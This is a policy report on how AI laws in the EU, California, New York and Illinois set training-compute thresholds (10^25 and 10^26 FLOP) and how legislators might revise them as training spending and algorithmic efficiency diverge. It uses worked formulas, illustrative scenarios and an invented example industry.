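# Setting and revising training-compute thresholds in AI law when spending and efficiency move apart

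## What training-compute thresholds are and where the law sets them

A training-compute threshold is an amount of computation, written into a law, that triggers a legal duty or presumption once a developer uses more than that amount to produce an AI model. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois use such thresholds to decide which models fall under their rules for the most capable AI systems, and a US executive order did the same from October 2023 to January 2025. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations in the European law and 10^26 in the American ones. Each figure stays the same until somebody with the power to change it does so, while developers' spending rises or falls each year and they learn to train better models with the same computation.

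### Operations, totals and powers of ten

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Each model at issue here consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters. A developer trains the model by repeatedly running data through it and adjusting the parameters to improve its output. The unit of training compute is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part.

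Chip makers use a similar abbreviation, FLOP/s, for the number of operations a chip can perform in a second. A compute threshold instead refers to the total number of operations used in training, so a developer with fewer or older chips can cross the same threshold by running them for longer.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), the fullest defence of these rules, gives the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used data-centre chip rated at 312 trillion operations a second. Running at that speed for a week, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a developer would need some 53,000 chip-weeks to reach 10^25 operations, for example 5,300 chips running for ten weeks, and ten times as many chip-weeks to reach 10^26. Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so they need more chips or more time.

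A 10^26 training run uses ten times as much compute as a 10^25 run. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. Their estimate assumes that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, and it excludes salaries and every experiment before the final run. They also report that the compute used for AI training has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that pace, a tenfold increase takes only about 20 months.

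### Why legislators count computation

Legislators want to find the models that could do large-scale harm, either because someone misuses them or because they fail while many people rely on them. No instrument measures that risk directly, especially not before the model exists. Heim and Koessler, writing at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, argue that training compute is the best stand-in available for a first sorting of models, and that it should be used only for that.

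Training compute is linked to risk through a model's prediction error and its capabilities. Researchers have found that models trained with more compute make smaller prediction errors (a lower "loss"), a pattern described by scaling laws. Models with a lower loss tend to be better at practical tasks. More capable models are more useful to someone with bad intentions, and more people come to depend on them.

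These connections are all loose. Larger models have done worse than smaller ones on some tasks, at least over some range of sizes. Abilities sometimes seem to appear suddenly while the loss falls smoothly. The damage an ability can do depends on who tries to misuse it, whether it also helps defenders, and how well public institutions cope with an attack or failure. Heim and Koessler therefore call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They also acknowledge that the correlation itself is disputed. The computer scientist Sara Hooker questioned it in 2024 and warned that such thresholds may soon become obsolete.

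Training compute is a crude measure, but it can still be useful because it is available very early. A developer can estimate it before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and has good commercial reason to do so when a run will occupy tens of thousands of chips. Developers can't test a model's abilities until the model exists, and some duties make sense only if they apply sooner. For example, a requirement to protect a model's parameters from theft does little good if it begins after they have sat on a poorly guarded server for three months.

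Compute is also hard to game. With a given design and training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold gets a weaker model, whereas the same developer might shift a score on a particular benchmark without much changing what the model can do. A developer with a better method can use less compute without getting a weaker model. Algorithmic efficiency (how much ability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute) keeps improving, and Heim and Koessler treat this as the ordinary progress of the field, not as evasion. That seems fair to developers, but a capable model below the threshold is outside the rule whether its developer was avoiding the law or had simply found a better method.

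Outsiders can sometimes check a developer's declared training compute. A cloud provider can see how much computing time a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design, so it can confirm the declared figure without exposing trade secrets. This works less well when the developer owns its data centres, because there is no outside provider to confirm the figure.

Finally, the cost of a training run rises roughly in proportion to its compute, so a high enough threshold exempts university groups and start-ups and covers companies that can afford a compliance department. How long that stays true depends on prices. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. If that continues, the $70 million run of 2024 would cost about $7 million seven years later, and smaller companies could afford it.

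They therefore conclude that cruder measures should trigger less burdensome and less final duties. The law can reasonably require a developer that crosses a compute threshold to notify a regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The test results should then determine which safeguards the developer must adopt, apart from a few precautions that it may drop if they prove unnecessary. Regulation in other fields already works this way. The EU's Digital Services Act reserves its risk assessments for online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, and the US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant has passed a set concentration before it starts a full ecological assessment. On this view, most AI rules need no compute threshold. For example, whether a hiring tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, and a model of any size can infringe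 copyright.

### The European Union: a presumption at 10^25

The EU AI Act has the lowest general training-compute threshold now in law and the most extensive rules around it. The Act sets duties for all "general-purpose" AI models, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and adds heavier duties for those it classes as having "systemic risk". Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, as consolidated to 27 July 2026, a model falls into that class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models.

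The number appears only in the second paragraph, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations. The rule has applied since 2 August 2025, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51*, an unofficial annotated copy. In July 2026, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus changed other parts of the Act but not this figure.

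A presumption is weaker than a definition because the provider can contest it. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most, once the model crosses the threshold or the provider knows that it will. With the notification, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model remains classified as posing systemic risk, and Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on.

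The Commission can also designate a model that stayed under 10^25, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. It uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, and the kinds of input and output the model handles (artificialintelligenceact.eu). The criteria also include compute, which the Commission may infer from the cost, duration or energy use of the training.

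The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also use the figure 10^23, as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, images or video. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, notes that a model below this figure may still count as general-purpose, and that one above it, such as a weather-forecasting model, may not. The figure bears on who owes the basic duties, but not on systemic risk.

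### The 2023 executive order: reports to the government at 10^26

The American threshold originated in Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2, printed in the Federal Register (2023), relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute that lets the president direct industry for national defence. It instructed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing powerful "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. A company had to describe its current and planned training and how it protected that training from sophisticated attackers. It also had to report who held the finished model's weights (parameters), how they were guarded, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harmful things. Crossing the threshold created no presumption about the model, and the order did not require permission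 to train one.

The order's drafters meant the figures to be temporary. The Secretary was to define which models the reporting duty covered and keep that definition up to date. Until the Secretary did so, the duty covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. Presumably the drafters set the biological threshold a thousand times lower because these specialised models are much smaller and the worry about them is narrower and more acute.

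Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations a second had a separate duty to report the clusters and their locations. This threshold measures speed rather than total computation. A cluster running at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, a little under twelve days. The order used both kinds of threshold in a plan to make US cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models. Again only until the Secretary decided otherwise, the plan covered a model if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster with a capacity of roughly 10^20 operations a second.

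President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, ending the federal reporting duty. By then, the threshold already appeared in state bills.

### The states: publication duties at 10^26

California's first attempt was SB 1047, which the legislature passed in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and costing more than $100 million in computing at market cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost above $10 million. The bill would have required developers to adopt a written safety protocol before training and to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting, among other things, that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models may overlook smaller, specialised ones that prove just as dangerous.

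Exactly a year later he signed a milder bill, SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), a law firm's note, quotes his office calling it the first frontier AI safety law in the nation. ("Frontier" here means the most advanced models of the day.) The enacted text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI laws. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which Heim and Koessler had advised leaving out. SB 53 replaces SB 1047's cost test with a revenue test, which sorts the companies above the compute threshold without changing the threshold itself.

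Anyone who trains a frontier model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a model. For a smaller company, the report need only give a contact mechanism, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. It must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punish employees who raise concerns. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as one in which the model helps with a biological weapon.

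A frontier developer whose group had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties. It must publish and follow a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and responds to the results, summarise those assessments in its transparency reports, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. The civil penalty, up to $1 million per violation, applies only to large frontier developers. A company with $400 million in revenue and a 10^26 model therefore has duties under the Act but is not subject to the civil penalty.

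New York arrived at nearly the same rule after revising its first version. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the legislature first passed a Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that combined 10^26 operations with computing costs above $100 million. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that she signed the amendments on 27 March 2026 and that they take effect on 1 January 2027.

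The bill amending the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* replaces the earlier text with California's definitions, including the 10^26 and $500 million thresholds. Its duties are somewhat stricter than California's. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, and it must pay a share of the regulator's costs. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations, though, as in California, they apply to large developers. Accredited New York colleges doing academic research are exempt.

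Illinois came third, when Governor Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* again sets thresholds of 10^26 and $500 million and allows 72 hours for reporting incidents. It also requires large frontier developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, and to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and disclosure statements are due from that day, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028.

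| Measure | Training compute | Further conditions | What crossing the line does | Status, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | More than 10^25 floating-point operations | General-purpose model | Creates a rebuttable presumption that the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, with duties to notify, evaluate, reduce risk, report incidents and secure the model | Applies since 2 August 2025 |
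| US Executive Order 14110, general line | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | None in the interim rule | Requires reports to the federal government | President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025 |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological line | More than 10^23 integer or floating-point operations | Training mainly on biological sequence data | Requires the same reports | Ended with the order |
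| California SB 1047 | More than 10^26 operations (3 × 10^25 or more for fine-tuning a covered model) | Compute cost above $100 million (above $10 million for fine-tuning) | Would have required a safety protocol and a means of full shutdown | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Requires a transparency report and incident reports; large developers also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
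| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million yearly revenue | As California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations | Heavier duties above $500 million yearly revenue | As California, plus a disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit for large developers | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |

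### What crossing a line costs

Suppose a company with $200 million in yearly revenue trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it in the EU and California. In the EU, it must notify the Commission and meet all the systemic-risk duties unless it can rebut the presumption, but in California it has no duties under SB 53.

The company's next model takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train. Its obligations in Europe stay the same, but California now requires the short transparency report, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. If the company's revenue then passes $500 million, the following year it must also produce the safety framework and the risk summaries, and it becomes exposed to penalties, although the model has not changed.

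A badly placed threshold therefore has different effects in the EU and California. Over-capture, which means covering models that the rule's purpose does not call for, is expensive in the EU because the developer must run a full risk-management programme for each such model or argue its case to the Commission. A smaller developer in California has to publish a web page and set up some reporting channels. Under-capture, which means missing models that the purpose does call for, is arguably worse in California. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below its threshold, whereas SB 53 contains no such power and only encourages developers to report incidents with models below 10^26 operations.

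In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three state laws substantially harmonized and expects them to operate as a national standard in practice. This is convenient for companies, but if 10^26 is the wrong threshold, it is wrong in all three states, and any state that corrects it alone will no longer match the others.

### A fixed number and a moving industry

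All these rules target a changing group of models. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of official questions and answers, explains that the systemic-risk class covers the most advanced models at a given point in time, or models with an equivalent impact, and that its membership may change. It describes 10^25 as the threshold that the Act lays down "initially". California's legislators wrote that they wanted to track the frontier while sparing smaller companies behind it, but they conceded in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too. The EU and California both provide for reviewing their figures. So far the figures have not changed. The AI Act has used 10^25 since its adoption in 2024, and in July 2026 Illinois enacted the number that a since-rescinded order had adopted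 as a stopgap in October 2023. If training compute had kept growing fourfold a year between October 2023 and July 2026, the largest runs would have become about forty times larger.

Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower and to raise a compute threshold, so choosing one direction will not solve the problem. Better algorithms let developers build a given ability with less computation, which favors lowering it. The threshold may need to rise if cheaper computation brings smaller companies over it, or if experience shows that models just above it are fairly harmless. The strength of these reasons depends on how much companies spend on training and how fast efficiency improves, and the two need not rise together. If spending stalls while efficiency keeps improving, fewer models than expected cross 10^26, and those below it become more capable every year. If spending grows faster than efficiency,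 many models that nobody had in mind when setting the threshold can end up above it.

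## Deciding what a threshold should hold constant

People who agree on the facts about AI training can still disagree about whether a threshold is too high or too low, because they want it to serve different purposes. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, a report for the news service MLex, called the EU's 10^25 threshold outdated and noted that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. A legislator who wants to supervise only the newest and largest models would agree and raise it. One who wants to supervise every model above a certain level of ability might also call it outdated, but would lower it, because developers can now reach that level with less computation.

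### Three possible aims

A legislator can try to hold constant the level of ability at which the law applies, the distance between the threshold and the largest training runs, or the number of models or developers a regulator has to supervise.

A law about harm would naturally aim to keep its threshold at the same level of ability. Any model that can help someone build a biological weapon will presumably still be dangerous in three years, when far more companies can build such a model. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closest to this aim. It would have let a state body update the threshold to cover models that "pose a significant risk of causing or materially enabling critical harms", according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology.

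Heim and Koessler treat the rate of efficiency gains as an upper limit on how fast a threshold may need to fall, because the risk from a given ability also depends on how well society copes with it. The right threshold could fall more slowly, stay where it is or even rise.

Keeping a threshold at a constant distance from the largest training runs makes sense if the main worry is unknown dangers. Heim and Koessler compare models with the largest runs of the day, which in mid-2024 used between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range covers only models trained with more compute than any existing one. They consider these the most important models to include because they may have dangerous abilities that nobody has seen before. Such a threshold covers few models, but it may miss dangerous ones trained with less compute. A threshold of 10^25 also covers the current leading models,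 which is reasonable if those models already show warning signs and governments want to check what companies say about them. A threshold of 10^24 gives a wide margin of safety but is the most likely of the three to burden companies whose models later prove harmless. Heim and Koessler considered it very cautious in 2024, though they thought it could become justified if society adapts too slowly.

A fixed threshold's position relative to the largest training runs changes over time. The 2023 executive order set its threshold at 10^26 operations, above the largest runs at the time. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), a forecast by a research group that tracks AI trends, lists Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the first model in its dataset above that threshold. xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, a month after the order was revoked.

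A threshold can be set to capture a constant number of models, which would suit a regulator whose staff can examine only so many in a year. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) recommend that the EU use its threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They advise against using it to track a particular level of ability, which they expect to become harder as algorithms improve. They would raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 because they think 10^25 would capture too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

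If a threshold stays at a constant distance from the largest training run, the number of models above it can still change with the market, a distinction the same study does not consistently make. Epoch AI projects that in 2030, 3 notable models will use more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run if only one or two developers can sustain the spending, 11 if past trends continue, and 56 if investment booms and spreads widely. A threshold at one tenth of the largest run would therefore give the regulator an easy workload or an impossible one, depending on the market. To keep the list at ten models in the 56-model case, the regulator would have to move the threshold much closer to the largest run.

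The number also depends on what the law counts. Epoch AI counts a model and the versions later trained from it as one, so V3 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are a single entry. A law that treated each version as a new model would count more models from the same industry. California's main duties attach to companies, rather than to each model as in the EU, so the number of developers is probably the better measure of the workload there.

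### Which aim the existing laws serve

Heim and Koessler argue that the EU has in effect chosen constant distance from the most advanced models. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those models but gives no date for the comparison. Heim and Koessler reason that legislators who meant the most advanced models of 2024 would have said so for the sake of legal certainty. They conclude that the definition refers to whichever models are most advanced at the time, and that the Commission has to update the compute threshold as those models change.

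This is a good reading of the definition, but the Act's instructions for revising the number could support either raising or lowering it. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and names algorithmic improvements and increased hardware efficiency as possible reasons. Keeping up with the state of the art means raising the number as training runs grow, but algorithmic improvements are the standard reason for lowering it.

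Heim and Koessler suspect that the Act's mention of hardware rests on a misunderstanding, because cheaper computation lets more companies build a model of a given size but doesn't make that model more dangerous. Their objection is right if the threshold is meant to hold ability constant. But they read the Act as holding constant the threshold's distance from the largest training runs, and on that reading hardware belongs on the list, because cheaper computation helps make those runs larger.

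The American texts are less clear about what a threshold should hold constant. The executive order called for updates "as needed on a regular basis" without saying what would make an update necessary, and California's findings mention both the frontier and the smaller companies behind it. France and Germany pressed the Commission to raise the EU threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, as Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). Their argument is about who has to comply, and a legislator who wants to hold ability constant has no reason to accept it unless the models it would exempt are harmless.

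In work published by the Institute for Law & AI, researchers use the term "governance misspecification problem" for cases where a legal proxy stops serving its purpose, and they include compute thresholds among their examples. Judging whether a threshold has failed in this way requires first knowing what its purpose was.

### How fast the aims move apart

Let T0 be the threshold a legislator considers right today, and let t be the number of years since. Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows by a factor of g each year, and algorithmic efficiency by a factor of a. If a is 3, a developer next year will need only a third as much compute to match a model trained this year.

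To hold ability constant, the threshold has to fall as fast as efficiency rises:

T(t) = T0 / a^t

To hold the distance constant, it has to stay at the same fraction of the largest run, so it rises as fast as that run grows:

T(t) = T0 × g^t

Dividing the second expression by the first gives (g × a)^t, so the ratio between the two thresholds grows by a factor of g × a every year.

There is no such formula for keeping the number of models above the threshold constant, because that number depends on how many developers there are and how their models' training compute is spread below the largest run. As a rough guide, Epoch AI's median projection is that the number of models within a factor of ten of the largest run will grow by 11 percent a year. If so, the threshold would have to rise slightly faster than g^t to keep the number of new models above it constant.

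Three values of g cover a wide range of futures, and the rest of the report uses them.

- **Trend, g = 4.6.** This is the growth rate that Epoch AI assumes will continue to 2030. It comes from spending that grows about threefold a year, hardware that delivers about 1.3 times as much computation per dollar each year, and training runs that gradually get longer.
- **Slowdown, g = 1.3.** Spending on the largest run and its length both stay flat, so only the improvement in hardware remains. This is harsher than Epoch AI's own conservative scenario, in which the most expensive cluster still reaches $30 billion by 2030.
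- **Overshoot, g = 6.** This value is illustrative. It corresponds to spending that grows about fourfold a year instead of threefold. Epoch AI's aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster in 2030 where the median has $200 billion. Spread over five years, the extra spending implies a g of a little over 6.

The next section gives the evidence for these rates. All three scenarios assume that a = 3, which a later section examines. The table starts from a threshold of 10^26.

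| What the threshold holds constant | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability, in any scenario | 10^26 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Distance, slowdown (g = 1.3) | 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| Distance, trend (g = 4.6) | 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 2.1 × 10^27 | 9.7 × 10^27 |
| Distance, overshoot (g = 6) | 10^26 | 6.0 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^28 |

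After three years, the thresholds needed for the two aims differ by a factor of about 59 in the slowdown, 2,600 on trend and 5,800 in the overshoot, so no single threshold between them comes close to serving both.

The ability row is the same in every scenario because g doesn't appear in its formula. A threshold that stays at 10^26 for three years ends up 27 times too high for the constant-ability aim, whether spending stalls or surges. Spending affects only how many models fall below it. For the constant-distance aim, the same threshold ends up about 2 times too low after a slowdown, 97 times too low on trend and 216 times too low after an overshoot. In practice, the spending and efficiency rates may be linked. Developers test new methods on the same expensive chips, so a long slump in spending could slow efficiency gains too.

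So a fixed threshold appears to work best in a slowdown, when it may be most misleading. At a g of 1.3, the largest runs take nearly nine years to grow tenfold, compared with 18 months on trend and 15 months in the overshoot. The list of covered models stays short, and few companies complain. Meanwhile, at an a of 3, the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold in a little over two years.

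The constant-ability result is sensitive to a, for which Epoch AI cites a range of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. Over three years, the low end would lower the threshold to 1.7 × 10^25 and the high end to 6.7 × 10^23. A legislator who chooses this aim relies on a poorly measured rate, whereas g can at least be estimated from the size of the largest runs.

The falling threshold is right only for models trained with the methods of the year in question. A model trained today with 5 × 10^24 operations is well below the level of ability the legislator meant to cover, and the arrival of newer methods over the next three years will not make it more capable. If the threshold has dropped to 3.7 × 10^24 by then, it will cover the old model anyway. Erben and colleagues suggest that a lowered threshold might therefore need a condition on the date of development. They would rather leave the spread of older abilities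 to other kinds of regulation and lower the threshold only as a last resort.

Under constant distance, if trends continue, a developer in year three could use almost 10^28 operations and stay uncovered. Its methods would also be 27 times as efficient as today's, so its effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency) could be about 2,600 times today's threshold. The regulator would have no duty to look at this model because somebody else had built a larger one. That might be fine if three years of supervision had shown its predecessors to be safe, but the formula raises the threshold whatever the supervision finds.

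### Weighing over-capture against under-capture

Even with the aim settled, any compute threshold will cover some models that turn out not to need supervision and miss some that do. Choosing the number means weighing these two errors against each other. Over-capture costs developers money and takes up the regulator's time, while under-capture leaves a risk that nobody was obliged to look for.

Here is an invented industry of 17 models. Suppose that somebody could know which of them the law's purpose calls for.

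| Training compute | Models that call for supervision | Models that do not |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 to 10^25 | 1 | 6 |
| 10^25 to 10^26 | 2 | 4 |
| Above 10^26 | 3 | 1 |

A threshold of 10^26 needlessly covers one model and misses three. A threshold of 10^25 needlessly covers five and misses one, and a threshold of 10^24 needlessly covers eleven and misses none. If each needless coverage carries a penalty of 1 and each miss a penalty of w, the total penalties are 1 + 3w, 5 + w and 11, respectively.

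| Threshold | Total cost if w = 1 | Total cost if w = 4 | Total cost if w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | **4** | 13 | 31 |
| 10^25 | 6 | **9** | 15 |
| 10^24 | 11 | 11 | **11** |

The best threshold depends on w, which is how many times worse it is to miss a risky model than to cover a harmless one. It is 10^26 if w is below 2, 10^25 if w is between 2 and 6, and 10^24 if w is higher. Only w changes between columns; the models stay the same. The cutoffs come from comparing the number of harmless and risky models in each band, starting from the top. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 covers four more harmless models and two more risky ones, which is worthwhile if w is above 2. Lowering it again to 10^24 covers six more harmless models and one more risky one, which is worthwhile if w is above 6.

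Nobody has this table for real models, and w is partly a moral judgement about how much definite expense to accept to avoid a disaster that might never happen. The exercise is still useful because w depends on the law's duties, which legislators do know. Heim and Koessler also conclude, in general terms, that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold, other things being equal.

The actual laws do the reverse, since the EU has the heavier duties and the lower threshold. Suppose that covering a harmless model is nine times as burdensome under the AI Act as under California's SB 53, and that both legislatures consider a missed model as bad as one needless coverage under the EU's rules. Then w is 1 in the EU and 9 in California, and the thresholds for the invented industry would be 10^26 in the EU and 10^24 in California. The Commission's power to designate smaller models strengthens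 the case for a higher EU threshold, while a provider's right to contest the presumption weakens it somewhat. The EU may simply be more worried about missed models, but it is at least as likely that nobody compared the two sets of duties when setting the numbers.

The simple sum also leaves out the limits on a regulator's time. Suppose the regulator can examine eight models properly and can't tell in advance which are risky. With a threshold of 10^26, it examines all four covered models, including three risky ones. At 10^25, it examines eight of ten, including on average four of the five risky ones. At 10^24, it examines eight of 17, including on average fewer than three of the six risky ones. The regulator therefore examines the fewest risky models under the lowest threshold, even though that threshold was chosen out of caution. The effect would be weaker in practice, because a real regulator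 would choose better than at random and developers would still have to test the models it never reached. But it is still a reason to be cautious about the constant-ability aim when spending is booming and the list of covered models grows every year.

A legislator worried about missing models that should be covered can also build a margin into T0. Companies improve models after the main training run, for example by fine-tuning them or connecting them to tools. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that the gain from current methods is equivalent to 5 to 30 times more training compute. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for future gains with a buffer of about tenfold. A legislator worried about models at 10^26 would then set the threshold at 10^25 and accept more over-capture.

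The best threshold changes over time even if w stays the same. Suppose the legislator with a w of 1 chose 10^26, and three years of slowdown followed. Few developers have trained anything larger, but better methods have made smaller models more capable. Seven of the twelve models between 10^24 and 10^25 now need supervision, as do six of the eight between 10^25 and 10^26 and all those above 10^26. Keeping the threshold at 10^26 now misclassifies 13 models, compared with 9 at 10^25 and 7 at 10^24. This is how a legislator who wants to hold ability constant would classify the models. One who wants to hold distance constant would class most of the same smaller models as followers that the law should leave alone, and would raise the threshold to 2.2 × 10^26.

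## Working out how much training compute the spending buys

A legislator has to estimate the growth rate g before using it, but companies mostly report amounts of money, such as capital spending, cloud bills and the price of a new data centre. Several decisions determine how many FLOP that money buys for any one model, and a company can change one decision without changing the others. Spending can therefore rise while training runs shrink, as seems to have happened at OpenAI in 2025.

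### From dollars to one training run

The training compute C of a developer's largest run is a product of six terms:

C = D × p × s × r × U × L

D is the capital spending, and p is the rated computing speed that a dollar buys. The developer uses a share s of its chips to train finished models and the rest to serve users or run experiments. The largest run uses a share r of the training chips. U is the fraction of rated speed that the chips reach, and L is the length of the run in seconds.

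One large site provides values for the first two terms. Epoch AI estimates that the Anthropic-Amazon data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has capital costs of about $35 billion and the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That comes to about $50,000 per "H100-equivalent", including the building and power supply.

| Step | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (D) | $35 billion | |
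| Chips bought (p) | $50,000 per H100-equivalent, each rated at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s | 700,000 chips, 6.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Share for training finished models (s) | 20 percent | 140,000 chips |
| Share of those in the largest run (r) | 50 percent | 70,000 chips, 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Speed reached in practice (U) | 50 percent of the rating | 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s |
| Length of the run (L) | 100 days | 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP |

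The chip's rating and the 50 percent utilisation come from worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The two shares and the length of the training run are invented. If the developer uses only 5 percent of its chips for training and stops after 50 days, the same $35 billion buys 3.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American one.

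The first two terms are growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the largest cloud companies raise their capital spending by about 70 percent a year and that AI chips become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the capacity bought each year grows about 2.2-fold. Epoch AI's measured figure is slightly higher, with quarterly additions of computing capacity growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have slowed further since then, but the evidence is not statistically significant and could reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

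A slump in spending would take time to affect training, because chips already bought stay in use. Suppose the world's stock of AI computing power has just tripled in a year, as Epoch AI estimates it did in 2025. If spending then stays flat, chips keep improving by 30 percent a year, and nobody retires old ones, the stock still grows by 87 percent in the first year, 60 percent in the second and 49 percent in the third.

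Installation adds a further delay. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, or about 12 million if it takes two. The conservative scenario in Epoch AI's forecast of model counts includes a similar delay, with developers finishing the clusters already under construction before investment levels off. If chip orders stop growing, the largest runs will probably keep growing for a year or more, and the slowdown value of g = 1.3 applies after that.

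### Who uses the chips, and for what

Worldwide spending is a poor guide to any one developer's training compute because the five best-equipped developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories within Google and Meta) together probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15 percent. Much of the rest runs recommendation feeds, smaller developers' models and systems for images or biology. A company may also train on chips it doesn't own. In 2026, xAI agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

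OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the world's total. A developer that keeps outgrowing the total will eventually have no more capacity to take over from others. If the two leading companies start with 20 percent of the world's computing power and grow 33 percent faster than the total, they will have about 80 percent within five years. To keep growing fourfold a year after that, they would need total capital spending to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. So g could fall well below its trend even without a slump, because the leading developers can't keep increasing their share.

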